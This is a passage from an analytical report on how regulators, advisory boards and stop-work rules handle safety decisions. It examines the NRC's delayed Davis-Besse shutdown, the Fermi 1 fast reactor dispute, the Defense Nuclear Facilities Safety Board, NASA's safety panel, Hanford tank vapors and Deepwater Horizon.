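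In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify a later date. By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of these plants that had neither agreed to inspect by the deadline nor won an extension. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002. The company told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, could affect the winter electricity supply, and would expose inspectors to more radiation.

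Travers (2001) sent the commissioners the draft order on 21 November in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. The order would have taken effect immediately and required the plant to shut down by 31 December. The case for it rested largely on the plant's resemblance to six other reactors from the same manufacturer. Inspectors had found cracked and leaking nozzles at all six, with cracks around the nozzles at three.

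FirstEnergy's camera inspections were becoming less complete. They covered 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, with boric acid deposits hiding the rest. According to the draft order, it was "highly probable" that the plant was already leaking, which would violate its license.

The license had a clear trigger, but nobody could detect a breach while the reactor was running. Leaks at Oconee had amounted to less than a gallon a year. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak at Davis-Besse's worst nozzle at 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the NRC's limit for leakage from an unknown source. The operator therefore had to shut down the reactor, as the order required, to check for leaks.

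### How 31 December became 16 February

*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, by the agency's internal investigator, the Inspector General (2002), gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 27 November a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could offer anything to make it unnecessary.

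FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, about halfway between the two dates. Until then, it would lower the cooling water temperature from 605°F to 598°F, limit maintenance on backup safety systems to keep them available, and provide a dedicated operator to respond to an accident. The company and the NRC later discovered that they had understood "dedicated" differently.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on 28 November to discuss the offer. In the first vote, three people chose to issue the order rather than accept the offer. For the second vote, the manager in charge asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would fail, or another significant safety event would occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that a nozzle failure was unlikely.

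Changing the question reversed the burden of proof. The draft order had rested on FirstEnergy's failure to show that the plant was safe. The second vote was on whether the NRC's experts expected an accident within seven weeks, and an engineer can answer "no" to that while still thinking the reactor should be off. The next day the director of the reactor office asked the three dissenters if they were comfortable with the outcome. They replied that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal disagreement, and the director dropped the order.

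The NRC also had a numerical estimate of the risk, which GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reconstructed:

1. The chance of a nozzle failure causing a serious loss of cooling water was about 1 in 50 per year.
2. If that happened, the chance of damage to the reactor core was about 1 in 370.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 per year.
4. For seven weeks, the NRC calculated a chance of about 1 in 200,000, although simply scaling the yearly figure gives nearer 1 in 140,000.

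GAO's consultants thought the risk estimate was too low because it left out corrosion of the reactor head. They also criticised the NRC for not calculating how uncertain the estimate was. GAO concluded that even this low estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted. NRC (2004) called that conclusion factually incorrect.

### The hole in the reactor head

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002 as agreed. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was just over an inch long. The staff's prediction about the danger they had studied was right.

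In early March, workers repairing the nozzles found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the carbon steel of the reactor head, a possibility the staff had not considered. The hole was about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the cooling water. The lining was not designed to contain the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. GAO called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

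This time the NRC controlled the restart. NRC (2002) cites a 13 March letter listing the steps the agency expected from the company, including getting NRC approval before restarting the reactor. The plant stayed shut down for two years, until March 2004.

An order in November would have uncovered the hole about seven weeks earlier but would not have prevented it, since it had probably been growing for several years. The better chance to prevent it came during a refuelling shutdown in 2000, when the NRC's resident inspector saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor head. Inspectors did not recognise how serious the signs were or fully pass them on. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, cites an NRC memorandum that acknowledged an "institutional failure" during that shutdown.

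FirstEnergy was also at fault. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay and agreed to pay $28 million.

### Did the owner's costs decide the matter?

The Inspector General concluded that a desire to reduce FirstEnergy's costs drove the delay "in large part". Staff said openly that they had considered the expense. One of the NRC's goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry, and the director of the reactor office argued that the agency could consider costs as long as the plant remained safe. In 1979, by contrast, the agency understood that it could not consider costs.

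The Inspector General also found that the NRC seemed to have informally required "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would shut a plant down. The director said he had lacked a legal basis for issuing the order, even though his office had drafted it and the agency's lawyers had raised no objection. The staff could not produce a record of how they had analysed FirstEnergy's offer and did not send the company a written explanation until a year later.

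Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for all five commissioners that one of the Inspector General's five findings was partly correct and the rest were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They argued that the NRC had considered costs only after its experts agreed that there was no significant safety concern, and that the August request had always allowed companies to justify a later date. They saw the order as a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. They accepted that the staff should have documented the decision sooner, but thought it unfair to judge them by a hole that nobody knew about.

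The commissioners were right about hindsight. The evidence on whether FirstEnergy's costs drove the decision is mixed, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to confirm or refute that claim. The criticism that the agency demanded too much proof is harder to answer. The commissioners were legally correct that an order "does not require absolute proof", but several staff members told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act without it. GAO called this a "Catch-22", since the agency wanted proof that it could get only by shutting the plant down.

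The NRC might not have needed an order to shut the reactor down. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that the company would have stopped the reactor before 31 December if the NRC's staff had remained unconvinced. A telephone call would have been enough, and the director confirmed that the company had made this offer. The NRC had ample power to act but no settled rule for deciding when evidence was strong enough to use it. The commissioners' assistants exposed this gap when they asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not in early January. The staff had chosen the date partly for convenience and had no good answer.

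GAO recommended written guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed. Staff would still have to use judgment in such cases, but guidance could have kept them focused on the draft order's question of whether FirstEnergy had justified running the plant without an inspection.

### The case that licensing costs too much

Many critics of the NRC complain that it blocks too much, mainly by taking too long to approve things. A company that has borrowed money for a project pays interest while it waits. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour for its reviewers' time, so a slow review costs the applicant more and the agency little. The agency admitted to some of the problem in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), which described a "longstanding concern" that its hearings on licensing and enforcement were less effective than they could be.

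In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump contrasted the 133 completed reactors that the United States had authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for much of the decline, accusing it of trying to protect people from remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks of having less nuclear power.

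The two newer reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, are weak evidence for that explanation. Their owners applied for a license in 2008 and received it in 2012, but did not finish the reactors until 2023 and 2024. The expected cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Licensing took a long time, but most of the delay came afterwards, during construction. Safety rules can also slow construction, because a builder may need approval to change a design. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also led utilities to cancel many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s.

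Safety shutdowns are easier to measure. In its answers to Senator Hart, the NRC estimated that nuclear plants were available 75% to 80% of the time, after allowing for refuelling, breakdowns and safety shutdowns. This was almost the same as the 76% to 81% for large coal plants with equipment to remove sulphur. Lost running time mattered more in some regions than in others. The NRC calculated that nuclear plants had to produce about 40% of their maximum output to match the cost of coal power in New England, but about 60% in the northern plains and Rocky Mountain states. These figures come from the agency whose orders were in dispute. They are also averages, so they don't reflect the losses of an owner whose plant is shut for two years, as Peach Bottom was.

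### Deadlines and independence since 2025

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to decide on applications to build and run new reactors within 18 months, and on applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. It also directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026. The order's remedy for a missed deadline is a cap on the fees the NRC can charge the applicant.

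A fee cap gives the NRC a reason to hurry, but a reactor application still needs the agency's explicit approval, unlike a drug application under the 1938 law. A reviewer who runs out of time can refuse the application, ask the agency to absorb the cost of more work, or approve it despite doubts. The effect on safety depends on which of these choices the agency's leaders reward.

The executive order also required the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Congress had already moved in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Both measures bring back some of the conflict that Congress tried to remove in 1974, but they don't recreate the AEC, because the Department of Energy still has the main job of promoting reactors.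 During the lapse in federal funding, the NRC continued some projects, including work under the executive order, according to a notice on *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002*, its web page about the restart of Davis-Besse.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has less independence than it had in 2001. A February 2025 executive order requires independent agencies to send significant regulations to the White House for review. That June the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, a year before *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the legal case against such dismissals. The NRC's staff can still order a reactor to shut down immediately.

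## Boards that can only advise

At Davis-Besse, the NRC had the power to stop a reactor but did not use it. Advisory bodies have no such power, but lawmakers have kept creating them and found several ways to make their advice harder to ignore.

### How advice gains force

Under mandatory consultation, an official must ask for advice before acting, and so can't avoid an awkward opinion by not requesting it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gained this protection in 1957, when Congress required it to review every application for a power reactor. Consultation also gives the adviser a chance to bargain. Harold Price, who ran reactor licensing for the AEC (the NRC's predecessor) in the 1950s, told the commissioners that the staff and the committee argued back and forth, sometimes revising the conditions, until both were satisfied.

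Publishing the advice brings in outsiders, such as neighbours, reporters, unions and members of Congress, who may have more influence than the adviser. After an accident, an official who ignored a public warning can't claim that nobody gave one.

Officials commonly ignore advice by thanking the adviser and doing nothing. A duty to accept or reject advice in writing addresses this by requiring the official to sign a decision and give reasons by a deadline. When the official is the problem, direct access to Congress or the President lets the adviser take the matter to someone with power over that official.

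All four methods leave the decision with whoever already held it. They make it slower or more embarrassing to refuse the board's advice, so they work only if somebody with influence is paying attention.

### A fast reactor near Detroit

In 1956 the reactor safeguards committee had almost none of these advantages. The AEC had created it and treated its letters as internal papers. This changed because of Fermi 1, a reactor that a group of companies wanted to build on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, led the group.

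Fermi 1 was a fast breeder reactor. Most power reactors use water to slow down the neutrons that split uranium atoms, but a fast reactor leaves them at high speed. A breeder turns a common form of uranium into plutonium, making at least as much new fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium would cool the reactor. Sodium carries heat very well, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

The AEC had a much smaller fast reactor in Idaho, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, with a worrying record. Under some conditions it had a positive temperature coefficient, meaning that the reaction sped up as the core got hotter. Designers want overheating to slow the reaction. On 29 November 1955, researchers ran a test with reduced cooling, knowing that it might melt the fuel. After a misunderstanding, the operator began to shut the reactor down by the slower of two methods. The chief scientist noticed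 and hit the fast shutdown control, but part of the core melted. The incident lasted about two seconds.

In a letter of 6 June 1956, described by Mazuzan, the safeguards committee found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that Fermi 1 could run at its proposed site without endangering the public. The committee wanted proof that the design could not have a positive coefficient as large as the Idaho reactor's. It also asked whether a melting core could break through the containment building, and whether falling pieces of fuel could come together and restart the reaction. Its last major request was for faster work on EBR-II, a larger experimental reactor that could serve as a prototype.

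Members disagreed about how likely this research was to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's review of fast reactors, was optimistic, but he wrote separately that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still affect safety. Engineers could use experiments to answer the questions they had already thought of, but they needed a prototype to find the others.

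### The permit and the quarrel

The letter might have stayed secret without a budget hearing. On 28 June Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read out the committee's conclusions to support a request for more research money.

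Murray also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC in Congress. When Anderson asked for the letter, the AEC sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee sent it back. Michigan's governor asked for a copy too, and the AEC refused.

On 1 August the commissioners voted 3 to 1 for a construction permit, with Murray against and the fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, absent because of illness. The majority reasoned that the company would still need a license to operate the reactor, and that research could answer the committee's questions during construction. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good and that waiting might delay an important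 program. Murray asked that the press release mention the split vote, and the other three refused.

The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, did not think the AEC had overruled its experts. He told the commissioners that the committee's views had not changed, then wrote to its members a week later that the AEC had "not gone against the advice of the Committee", because it had tied the project to an expanded research programme. The committee had never asked the AEC to refuse the construction permit, and Brooks had told AEC staff that he did not know whether they should issue one. The AEC's secrecy is harder to defend. It approved the reactor while withholding the committee's doubts from the state where the company would build it, and released the letter only on 9 October.

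### Congress makes the committee's letters public

Anderson's staff spent the following months studying how the AEC licensed reactors, and in March 1957 the senator introduced a bill to write the committee into law and publish its reports. AEC officials objected. Commissioner Willard Libby had warned that it might be impossible to keep good people on the committee if the public could learn their individual positions. Kenneth Fields, the general manager, expected publication to make the reports less candid and to take up members' time. When McCullough polled the members by telephone, they agreed to let Congress see the letters it had asked for, but most did not want this to become routine.

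Anderson won by attaching the proposal to the Price-Anderson bill, which the AEC badly wanted and which would have the government cover part of the damage from a reactor accident. An AEC-sponsored study had just estimated that the worst accident at a reactor about 30 miles from a large city, much like Fermi 1, might kill up to 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion of property damage. The study put the chance of a major release of radioactive material at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year for each reactor, but acknowledged that these numbers had no demonstrable basis. Private insurers would not cover anything close to the estimated damage. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant in Illinois if the bill failed, and the AEC accepted Anderson's additions.

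The act became law on 2 September 1957. It required the committee to review each power reactor application and make its report public, and the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application. Representative Chet Holifield proposed an amendment to prevent the AEC from issuing a license if the committee's report was adverse, which would "give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The House overwhelmingly rejected the amendment, so the AEC could still issue a license despite an adverse report.

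### The unions go to court

Three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo had already challenged the Fermi 1 permit. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled for them, two to one. It held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and ordered work at the site to stop. Construction continued while the government and the company appealed.

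The Supreme Court reversed this decision by seven votes to two on 12 June 1961. *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961) concerned a permit to build the reactor but not to operate it, and the majority held that the AEC could defer its definitive safety finding until it considered the operating license. The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had told Anderson that the AEC would consider that question later and that it was not one for the Court.

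Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". This is a serious objection to licensing in two steps, but the committee's later letters suggest that evidence, as well as momentum, persuaded it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) listed what had changed since 1956. Fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union had been running for some time, and the Idaho reactor had operated with two new cores. The committee wrote that the data had removed its earlier reservations, and it supported operation at up to one megawatt of heat. In November 1964 it approved the full 200 megawatts.

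### The fuel melts

Fermi 1 started its first chain reaction in August 1963, and its operators kept it at very low power until the end of 1965. In June 1966 they noticed that the sodium leaving one fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, was 20% to 25% hotter than the sodium leaving others. By August some readings were 40% to 47% higher. The operators moved four assemblies to find out whether the fuel or the thermometers were at fault, and restarted the reactor on 4 October.

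According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), the reactor had reached about 15% of full power the next afternoon when operators again saw high temperatures and found they had withdrawn the control rods further than that power level should have required. At 3:09 pm, radiation alarms went off and the building's ventilation closed automatically. The operators shut down the reactor. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted, but nobody was hurt.

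A loose piece of zirconium had blocked the sodium. The piece came from a liner that the builders had added late in the project to protect metal guides at the bottom of the reactor vessel. They wanted molten fuel to spread over the guides instead of collecting in one place, where it might restart the nuclear reaction. Lochbaum (2013) reports in *Meltdown Proof* that the piece cut off about 97% of the flow to the two assemblies, and that nearly 40% of one and about 25% of the other melted as a result.

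This was only partly the accident the committee had feared. Fuel melted, as it had worried, but the temperature coefficient did not cause the melting, the molten fuel did not restart the reaction, and the containment did not break. The blockage came from a device meant to prevent fallen fuel from reassembling, one of the dangers in the committee's letter. Brooks had expected trivial details to cause trouble, and a few badly fastened sheets of metal did, so his prediction was closer than the committee's.

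A veto in 1956 would have prevented the accident by blocking the reactor, at least until the research was done. It would probably not have exposed the problem with the liner, which was not yet in the design, and even the prototype the committee wanted might have lacked one. By 1966 the committee had approved operation at more than six times the power at which the fuel melted. The operators had the last good chance to avoid the accident, since they had seen high temperatures for four months.

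The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (December 1969) supported a restart. The company had fitted guards at the fuel assembly inlets so that a loose object could not block them in the same way. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

### A duty to answer at the nuclear weapons plants

The Energy Department owns the plants where the United States makes and takes apart nuclear weapons. It also regulates the plants' safety, and the NRC does not license them. Congress ended a similar arrangement for civilian reactors in 1974. In 1988, amid concern about the department's safety record, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch over the weapons plants.

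The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's legal mission is to give the Energy Secretary "independent analysis, advice, and recommendations," according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an Energy Department presentation (Sosson, 2026). The law calls the Secretary both "operator and regulator" of the defense nuclear facilities. The board may recommend changes to a facility's design, operation or safety standards. It does not oversee the Navy's reactors or the transport of nuclear explosives and material. The board has inspectors at five sites, and the department sends it more than 3,000 documents a year.

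A formal recommendation starts a procedure with deadlines:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It issues the recommendation and publishes it, except for any classified parts.
3. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part. The board can allow up to 45 more.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board can reaffirm or revise its advice. The Secretary must then make a final decision, publish the reasons and report to Congress.
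5. If the Secretary accepts, the department must produce a plan for carrying out the recommendation. It must explain itself to Congress if the work will take more than a year.

The Secretary can also report that a recommendation is impracticable because of its cost or its effect on the weapons stockpile, but must send that report to the President and Congress.

If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it sends its recommendation to the President as well as the Secretary. The Secretary advises the President, who decides whether to accept the recommendation. The board cannot order anyone to stop work, even in an emergency.

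The board made about 60 formal recommendations in its first 35 years. Energy Secretaries accepted most of them, sometimes only in part, and seldom refused one outright. This record is good for a body that can't compel action, but it probably overstates the board's influence. A board that wants a high acceptance rate can avoid recommending things it expects the Secretary to refuse, and accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out. Sosson notes that a 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety requirements, which the Secretary accepted in 2021, was still on the department's list of continuing priorities in April 2026. The list also included a 2019 recommendation about the South Carolina plant that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons.

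### A board without a quorum

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board should have five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. It needs three for a quorum and has lacked one since January 2025. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reported in August that the board had two members, one of whom was about to leave. A 2019 law had made the shortage harder to manage by barring most members from staying on after their terms ended. Thomas Summers, the acting chair, left on 18 October, which made Patricia Lee the only member.

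The board oversees the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper there, reported that after a full year without a quorum the board could offer "only nonbinding advice". The phrase is a little confusing, because the board's formal recommendations don't bind the Secretary either. But the Secretary must reply to a formal recommendation, which isn't required for an ordinary letter.

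That year ended in January 2026. Unless the Senate has confirmed at least two more members since then, the board has spent most of 2026 without its main power. Its staff can still inspect plants. Before leaving, Summers gave senior staff the authority to demand reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes continuing work on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, the subject of a report the board sent to the department eight days before Summers left.

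### NASA's safety panel

On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Later that year Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's safety studies and plans and to advise its Administrator on hazards. The Administrator appoints up to nine members. The panel cannot veto a launch, and the original law gave it no right to an answer comparable to the weapons board's.

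The warnings of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel have tended to be right about the general danger but to miss the specific fault. The presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that the panel's work had not been specific or immediate enough to prevent the accident. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as the panel's chair, told Congress that he was more worried about shuttle safety than at any time in his years of work on the panel. He was concerned that NASA was putting off safety improvements to save money, and he expected the danger to grow over the long term. Less than ten months later, Columbia broke up because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing, a fault he had not mentioned in his warning.

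NASA could hardly have grounded the shuttle over a general worry about budgets, but it could have funded the improvements. The New York Times reported after the accident that NASA had instead removed five of the panel's nine members following its warnings, and that a sixth, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, had quit in protest. Some of those who left believed NASA wanted to silence them. NASA said it had wanted younger members with different skills. Both explanations could be true, and the panel had no way to settle the question because the official it advised also chose its members.

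After the Columbia accident, investigators and members of Congress criticised NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel for having too little influence. All nine members resigned in September 2003 so that NASA could start again with a new panel, which it then appointed. In 2005 Congress required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to the NASA Administrator.

The new panel has made good use of publicity. In February 2020 it revealed at a public meeting that engineers had found a second serious software error in Boeing's Starliner spacecraft during an uncrewed test flight two months earlier. The error could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide after they separated. Engineers had corrected it during the flight, so the panel did not prevent an accident, but NASA and Boeing had to explain the error to the public the next day. Boeing repeated the uncrewed flight in 2022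 before carrying astronauts. The panel remains a statutory body that can report directly to Congress, although the Administrator still picks its members.

The table compares the legal position of the three bodies.

| Advisory body | Must anyone consult it? | Must anyone answer it? | Access to Congress or the President | Who appoints its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safeguards committee | Yes, on power reactor applications under the 1957 law | Not under the 1957 law | Mainly through published reports | The commission it advises |
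| Defense nuclear safety board | No general duty to wait for its advice | Yes, the Energy Secretary, in writing | Both, with the President deciding on severe threats | The President, with Senate consent |
| NASA's safety panel | NASA refers plans to it | No fixed statutory deadline | Annual report to Congress | NASA's Administrator |

### Is there a case for leaving out the veto?

Supporters of advisory boards argue that advisers speak more freely when their advice isn't binding. The Fermi 1 case partly supports this. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger and leave the AEC to decide how much risk to accept. If its letter would have ended the project, the committee might have demanded stronger evidence before expressing doubt, as the NRC's staff did at Davis-Besse. AEC officials made the same argument against publication, but it looks weaker there. After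 1957 the committee wrote hundreds of public letters, many with reservations, and NRC records show that it has also met in public since 1973. Some members may have softened their language, but publication did not stop the committee from raising problems.

Access, another supposed advantage of advisory boards, seems to depend more on a legal right to it than on the goodwill a board earns by being unable to stop work. A plant manager may talk more openly to an inspector who can't shut the plant, and the weapons board's thousands of documents suggest that this can work. But in 2018 the Energy Department still issued an order restricting the board's access to information and facilities, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right to both.

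An advisory board also leaves responsibility with the agency, which makes the decision and takes the blame. If a board can instead block a project, the agency may treat the board's silence as proof of safety and do less checking of its own. People can hold the agency responsible only if they can see what it was told and how it replied. In 1956 the AEC was fully responsible for the Fermi 1 permit, but it hid the committee's letter and kept the split vote out of its announcement. The weapons board's procedure is much better in this respect, because a Secretary who rejects its advice has to sign the rejection.

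Nobody has much reason to sue a board whose opinion has no legal effect, whereas a company that loses a license because of a board's veto would probably go to court. But an advisory board can still contribute to litigation, because its advice can become evidence against the agency that received it. The Fermi 1 case lasted almost five years. When the unions won in the appeals court, a spokesman for the auto workers said the ruling showed that nobody should brush aside the scientists on the safeguards committee.

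None of these arguments deals with what happens when a board can't function. If a licensing body loses its quorum, applicants can't get their permits and will press the government to fill the seats. The weapons plants don't need the safety board's permission to operate, so vacancies on the board don't disrupt their work. The President, who is responsible for the plants, also decides when to nominate new members and has little reason to hurry.

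## Stop-work authority inside an organisation

Stop-work authority lets people inside an organisation order work to stop. An electrician at a nuclear weapons plant has this power, although the safety board for those plants does not. People inside the organisation often notice a danger before any inspector or board does, but they also depend on the organisation for their pay, which can make the power hard to use.

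### Who may stop a task, and who may restart it

Companies that drill for oil and gas in US federal waters must have a safety management programme. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates them, made stop-work authority part of it in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The text in force in August 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, sets out a short procedure:

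1. Anyone on the facility, including a contractor's employee, may stop a task or refuse to do it when there is an imminent risk. This means a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.
2. Everyone told to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the task makes sure that it stops in a safe and orderly way, since abandoning a job halfway can also be dangerous.
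3. Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the risk is absent or has passed.
4. The company records that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

Ultimate work authority is the power to make final decisions about operations on the facility. The company must give it to a specific person, and everyone aboard must always know who that is. If several rigs or vessels are working together, one person holds it for all of them. The rule doesn't require this person to consult whoever stopped the work.

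The Energy Department's rule for its contractors, in the eCFR, is similar but sets more conditions. Workers may decline a task that seems to pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury if there is too little time to report the hazard in the normal way. They may also stop work when they discover a serious hazard, but must do so in a "justifiable and responsible manner".

Both rules prohibit reprisals. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the department's contractor employees can also file a formal complaint if they face retaliation for refusing dangerous work, and the case can go before an administrative judge. Workers can request an investigation anonymously, according to the Department of Energy's *Job safety and health* (2024), a poster that contractors display.

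Each contractor writes its own detailed procedure, and the procedures differ most on how work restarts. The *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) of SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, requires several signatures to restart work after an imminent-danger stop. Berkeley Lab (2025) requires the division doing the work and the laboratory's safety staff to agree before work restarts. The Department of Energy's *Stop Work* (2010), written for the Hanford site, set the strictest condition by keeping a disputed stop in place until the union's safety representative and management agreed to lift it.

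| Workplace | What justifies a stop | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore facility | Imminent risk to people or the environment | The person with ultimate work authority |
| SLAC | Imminent danger | An associate laboratory director, after the department head and safety staff agree; the building manager then releases the work |
| Berkeley Lab | Imminent danger to people, the environment or public safety | The responsible division and the safety staff, by consensus |
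| Hanford (2010 procedure) | Anything the worker believes is unsafe, or unclear instructions | The manager and the worker, or else management and the union's safety representative |

Under SLAC's procedure, anyone who thinks a restart is unjustified can appeal, but one of the two people who hear the appeal is the associate director who authorised the restart.

The Energy Department is loosening some of the rules surrounding stop-work authority. Its *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026), a January proposal, covers contractors that build or run reactors for its Office of Nuclear Energy. The department's *Approval of a permanent variance from certain requirements* (2026) recommended that these contractors follow the proposed terms until a final rule takes effect. The listed changes do not remove the right to stop work, but they would end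 the department's individual approval of contractors' written safety programmes, which contain the procedures for using that right. This approval was already fairly weak, because a programme counts as approved if the department does not respond within 90 days.

### Eight months of supplied air at Hanford

Hanford made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and 56 million gallons of its most dangerous waste sit in 177 underground tanks. Workers had complained for years that vapors from the tanks made them ill. The contractor that ran the tanks, Washington River Protection Solutions, required workers to breathe bottled air around the older, single-walled tanks but considered this unnecessary around the 28 newer ones.

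On 11 July 2016, a council of Hanford unions stopped work at the newer tanks. *Some Hanford workers stop in vapor dispute* (Geranios, 2016) reported that more than 50 workers had sought medical examinations in the preceding months and that doctors had cleared nearly all of them to return to work. Nobody knew exactly what was in the vapors because the tanks' contents were not fully known. The contractor's president publicly called stopping work a right and a responsibility.

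In a letter quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Union Group Calls Halt to Hanford Tank Work Without Respirators* (2016), the unions announced a "standing stop work order" until everyone inside the tank farms' fences wore supplied air. The contractor accepted this condition within days and work continued, Weapons Complex Monitor's *Work Continues at Hanford Tank Farms Following Stop Work Order* (2016) reported. According to a later *Settlement Agreement* over the vapors, the two sides signed an agreement on 31 August that included testing the cartridges of ordinary filter respirators. Cary's *Hanford officials, unions agree on limited change to vapor protection* (2017) reported that they began to relax the supplied-air requirement in March 2017, at first only under limited conditions.

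The stop put the burden of proof on the contractor, as a license would have. The contractor had to test whether cheaper protection was good enough while workers used the safer kind. This counts against the objection that the unions used a safety power to win a dispute they would otherwise have had to bargain over, though the medical examinations don't clearly prove the unions right.

Most of Hanford's stops are probably much smaller. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm* reported that a single union employee halted work across the tank farms for about a day over beryllium, a toxic metal. In August 2018, one or more workers stopped work at one tank farm on a Friday because of a hole discovered the day before, and most of the work resumed on Monday, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Wrap Up* (2018).

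### Deepwater Horizon

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority too. On 20 April 2010 the rig, owned by Transocean, was finishing a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew had to test whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays down.

The pressure in the drill pipe kept coming back and eventually reached 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew repeated the test on a second pipe, which showed no flow, and explained the first reading as a "bladder effect" caused by heavy fluid higher up. Experts later told the staff of the national commission on the spill that there was no such effect. The crew accepted the test and went on replacing the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding back the oil and gas, with seawater. About two hours later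 the well blew out, killing eleven people.

In its 2011 investigation, the federal offshore regulator named the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause. But somebody has to recognise a danger before they can use stop-work authority, and the people running the test had persuaded themselves that there wasn't one. A rule that an unexplained test result stops the job, regardless of anyone's opinion of it, would have suited this situation better.

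The Coast Guard's investigation also found that command did not pass cleanly from Transocean's rig manager to the captain after the first explosion. The manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the captain was in charge in an emergency, but the captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect the rig. The later requirement that everyone know who holds ultimate work authority addresses this kind of confusion.

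### How often workers speak up

The national commission also reported a survey that Transocean had commissioned a few weeks before the blowout. Researchers questioned hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs. The researchers rated the Deepwater Horizon relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, yet 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. This figure doesn't show how many crew members were afraid themselves, or how many feared reprisals for stopping a job, which is harder than reporting a problem.

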